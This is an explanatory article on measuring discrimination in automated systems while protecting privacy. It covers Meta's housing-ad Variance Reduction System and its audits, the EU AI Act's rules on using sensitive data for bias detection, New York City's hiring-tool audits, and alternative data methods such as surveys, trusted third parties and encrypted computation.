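In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled at once. The department alleged that Meta's software used traits such as race and sex to help decide which users in an advertiser's target audience would see a housing ad. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act. Meta also agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who sees housing ads.

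Meta's Variance Reduction System compares an advertisement's eligible audience with the people who actually see it. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. The system weights them by how many advertisements they saw. It takes users' sex from their own profiles and estimates their race with BISG, assigning people to a group if the probability is at least 50%. It then calculates

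variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 60% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta would have to shift a tenth of all views from women to men to match the eligible audience. Its software shifts views by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid in the automated auction for each view.

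The part of the software that adjusts bids does not receive any user's race or sex, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). It uses the latest variance and a mathematical summary of the user. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) says that Meta may use estimated race only for aggregate measurements. Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed the system, adds in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that Meta keeps neither self-reported nor inferred race in its user database.

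### How noise protects individuals

Exact totals can still expose a person. If Meta recorded the number of Hispanic viewers before and after one more person saw an advertisement, the difference would reveal that person's estimated race. Meta therefore updates the counts only after a batch of views and adds random noise to them.

The noise is meant to provide differential privacy, the technique that Google's Urania applies to chatbot conversations. Formally, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S, the method must satisfy

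P(result in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the person).

The same limit applies with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. If ε is 0.1, including someone can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. For a simple count, a common method of achieving this adds random noise that shifts the count up or down by about ten on average. That hardly matters for a group of 10,000 but makes a count of 15 almost meaningless.

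Guidehouse found the same pattern when it ran Meta's process on invented users. Noise raised the average variance only from 5.60% to 5.63%, so it probably did not help Meta pass the settlement's test. But when Meta processed the same data 30 times, the variance of one advertisement ranged from 1.56% to 10.79%. The settlement's test is how many advertisements stay within 5% and 10%, so this one could have met both limits or neither, depending on the noise.

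Meta has not disclosed ε or the size of the batches, even to the reviewer, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the noise provides. Imana and colleagues also question the need for the noise, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can run BISG. That is a good objection to treating the race estimate as a secret, but the noise also makes it harder to work out whether a particular person saw an advertisement.

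### What the reviewers found

Guidehouse checked Meta's results for September to December 2023. For housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views, they were as follows.

| Measure | Required share of advertisements | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex no more than 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Variance by sex no more than 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Variance by estimated race no more than 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
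| Variance by estimated race no more than 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied. It could not examine individual users' records, which protected their privacy but meant it had to take the underlying counts largely on trust. Meta had also proposed the firm and was paying it, with the Justice Department's consent. The review was still useful because Guidehouse's questions led Meta to discover that over a quarter of its audience samples were smaller than they should have been. Guidehouse concluded that the fault was too small to change the result.

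Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of advertisements on topics such as golf and hair care, labelling one in each pair as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs used to test variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the system also reduced the number of people reached by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six hair-care tests, both of the groups being compared saw the advertisement less often.

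Meta does not report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter file, which does. They uploaded lists of 30,000 people, choosing Black voters from some media markets and white voters from others, and inferred each viewer's race from the market where the view occurred. This was function creep, although for a good cause, because the voters had given the state their details to register to vote and the researchers used them to audit Meta.

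The settlement's measure counts views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. The targets also let Meta leave 19% of the larger housing advertisements above the 10% limit for race. Those could be the largest ones, and in a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta exploited this allowance.

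Researchers tested a simpler alternative to Meta's current system, which split the ad budget equally among racial groups and ran a separate campaign for each. The alternative reached more people in every group for the same money. However, Meta would have to use each person's inferred race to decide which campaign to show them, whereas its current system uses race only in totals.

The settlement and its restrictions on Meta ended on 27 June 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022). Meta does not seem to have said whether it still runs the system. The government may not press the company to keep running it, since President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. The researchers' experiments give some reason to doubt that Meta would do as much voluntarily as it did under the settlement. Meta had extended the system to job and credit advertisements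 without a legal duty, but in the tests it barely changed who saw advertisements with those labels.

### The EU's exception for sensitive data

The EU AI Act addressed the same problem by letting some companies process the sensitive data itself. Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, applied to providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. They could use data on ethnicity, religion or health if this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, under these conditions:

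- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse and applies strong security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised staff can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
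- The provider records why it needed the data.

Taken literally, the fourth condition would keep the data from an independent auditor, who might be the best person to hold it.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the change extends the legal basis for bias detection. Article 4a applies to companies that use AI systems as well as those that build them, and it also covers systems that are not high-risk. A bank that buys a scoring model can therefore rely on the article to test the model on its own customers. DLA Piper reports that providers of high-risk systems must still meet every safeguard, including showing that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

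The EU's data protection authorities warned in January that the package must not lower protection of fundamental rights. According to Mondaq, their main concerns included the use of sensitive data to look for bias. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the final law kept the words "strictly necessary", but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) says the package "weakens or complicates" the safeguards on such data.

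The timing supports EDRi's worry. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk hiring and credit systems until December 2027, including the duty to examine training data for bias. For more than a year, companies will have wider permission to use sensitive data but no matching obligation under the act to look for discrimination.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50% of white candidates, the highest rate of any group, and 40% of Black candidates, the ratio for Black candidates is 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

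City guidance does not allow auditors to infer candidates' race, so they rely on what candidates report or on test data. This avoids BISG's errors and lets candidates choose whether to disclose their race, but an audit may omit many candidates.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and the law lets employers decide whether a tool influences hiring enough to be covered.

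State comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17 possible violations. According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the city struggled most with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

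The city first needed to know which employers were using the tools. More data about job applicants would not have solved this problem, and the city could have demanded the information from employers without learning any candidate's race.

### Other ways to get the data

An auditor rarely needs to know everyone's race. If 400 applicants from each of two racial groups volunteer their race, and the lender approved 70% of one group and 50% of the other, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 7 points, which is small enough to show a serious problem. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 35,000 volunteers in total. People who refuse to answer because they distrust the company may have had different experiences from those who reply, and a larger survey can't correct for that.

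A trusted third party can hold the sensitive data instead of the company. Airbnb has a research partner look at guests' photos and first names and record what race a host would probably perceive. Airbnb then analyses a version of the data that should not let it identify individuals. It found that in 2021 guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. The partner still sees the photos, so users have to trust it as well as Airbnb.

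Encrypted computation can remove the need for any one organisation to know a person's race. Suppose a survey records 1 for a member of group B and 0 for everyone else. For someone in group B, it might send 734 to one server and 267 to another. Each number is random on its own, but they add up to 1,001, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. To count the approved applicants from group B, each server adds up its numbers for everyone the lender approved. Adding the two totals and again keeping the remainder gives the count (larger groups need a larger divisor), but neither server learns anyone's answer.

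In 2022 Meta announced a test of this approach on Instagram. The survey company YouGov would ask users their race, and outside institutions would hold parts of the encrypted answers. The method fails if the servers combine their data. A count for a list of one person would also reveal that person's race, so the servers need to refuse small lists or add noise to the counts.

| Method | Who can learn a person's group | Main weakness |
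|---|---|---|
| Inference from name and address | The company, with some error | Distorted gaps; no use for disability |
| Voluntary survey | Whoever runs it | People who do not answer |
| Trusted third party | The third party | One organisation to trust, or to hack |
| Encrypted computation | Nobody, if the servers do not cooperate | Complexity; it still needs people to answer |

For hiring tools, an auditor can also submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, which uses no real applicant's data. This would catch a model that reacts to names, but not one that penalises career breaks or attendance at certain schools when these are more common in one group.

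### Privacy as protection and as an excuse

Privacy advocates have good historical reasons to fear records of race and religion. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army tables showing how many Japanese Americans lived in each small area, without naming anyone, and the army used the tables to plan their removal to internment camps. Differential privacy would not have prevented this, because it hides individuals while leaving the totals for large groups roughly intact. Another objection to inferring race is that people who decline to state it in a survey can't stop a company from estimating it by running their surname through BISG.

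A company that holds no data on race can say that nobody has shown it discriminates. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2008 that the lack of data on race and sex outside mortgage lending made it harder for regulators to detect discrimination. EDF (2026), which represents disabled people in Europe, warns that biased AI can cause them "real harm". Disabled people have particular reason to want better data, since auditors cannot infer disability from a name and would otherwise depend on health records or on people's willingness to answer.

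The privacy objection applies most strongly to permanent records that a company or government can search by name, and much less to a survey of volunteers whose answers the company never receives. A general ban on collecting race data also protects people less than it appears to, because a lender that wants to discriminate already has every applicant's surname and address, which it can use to guess their race.
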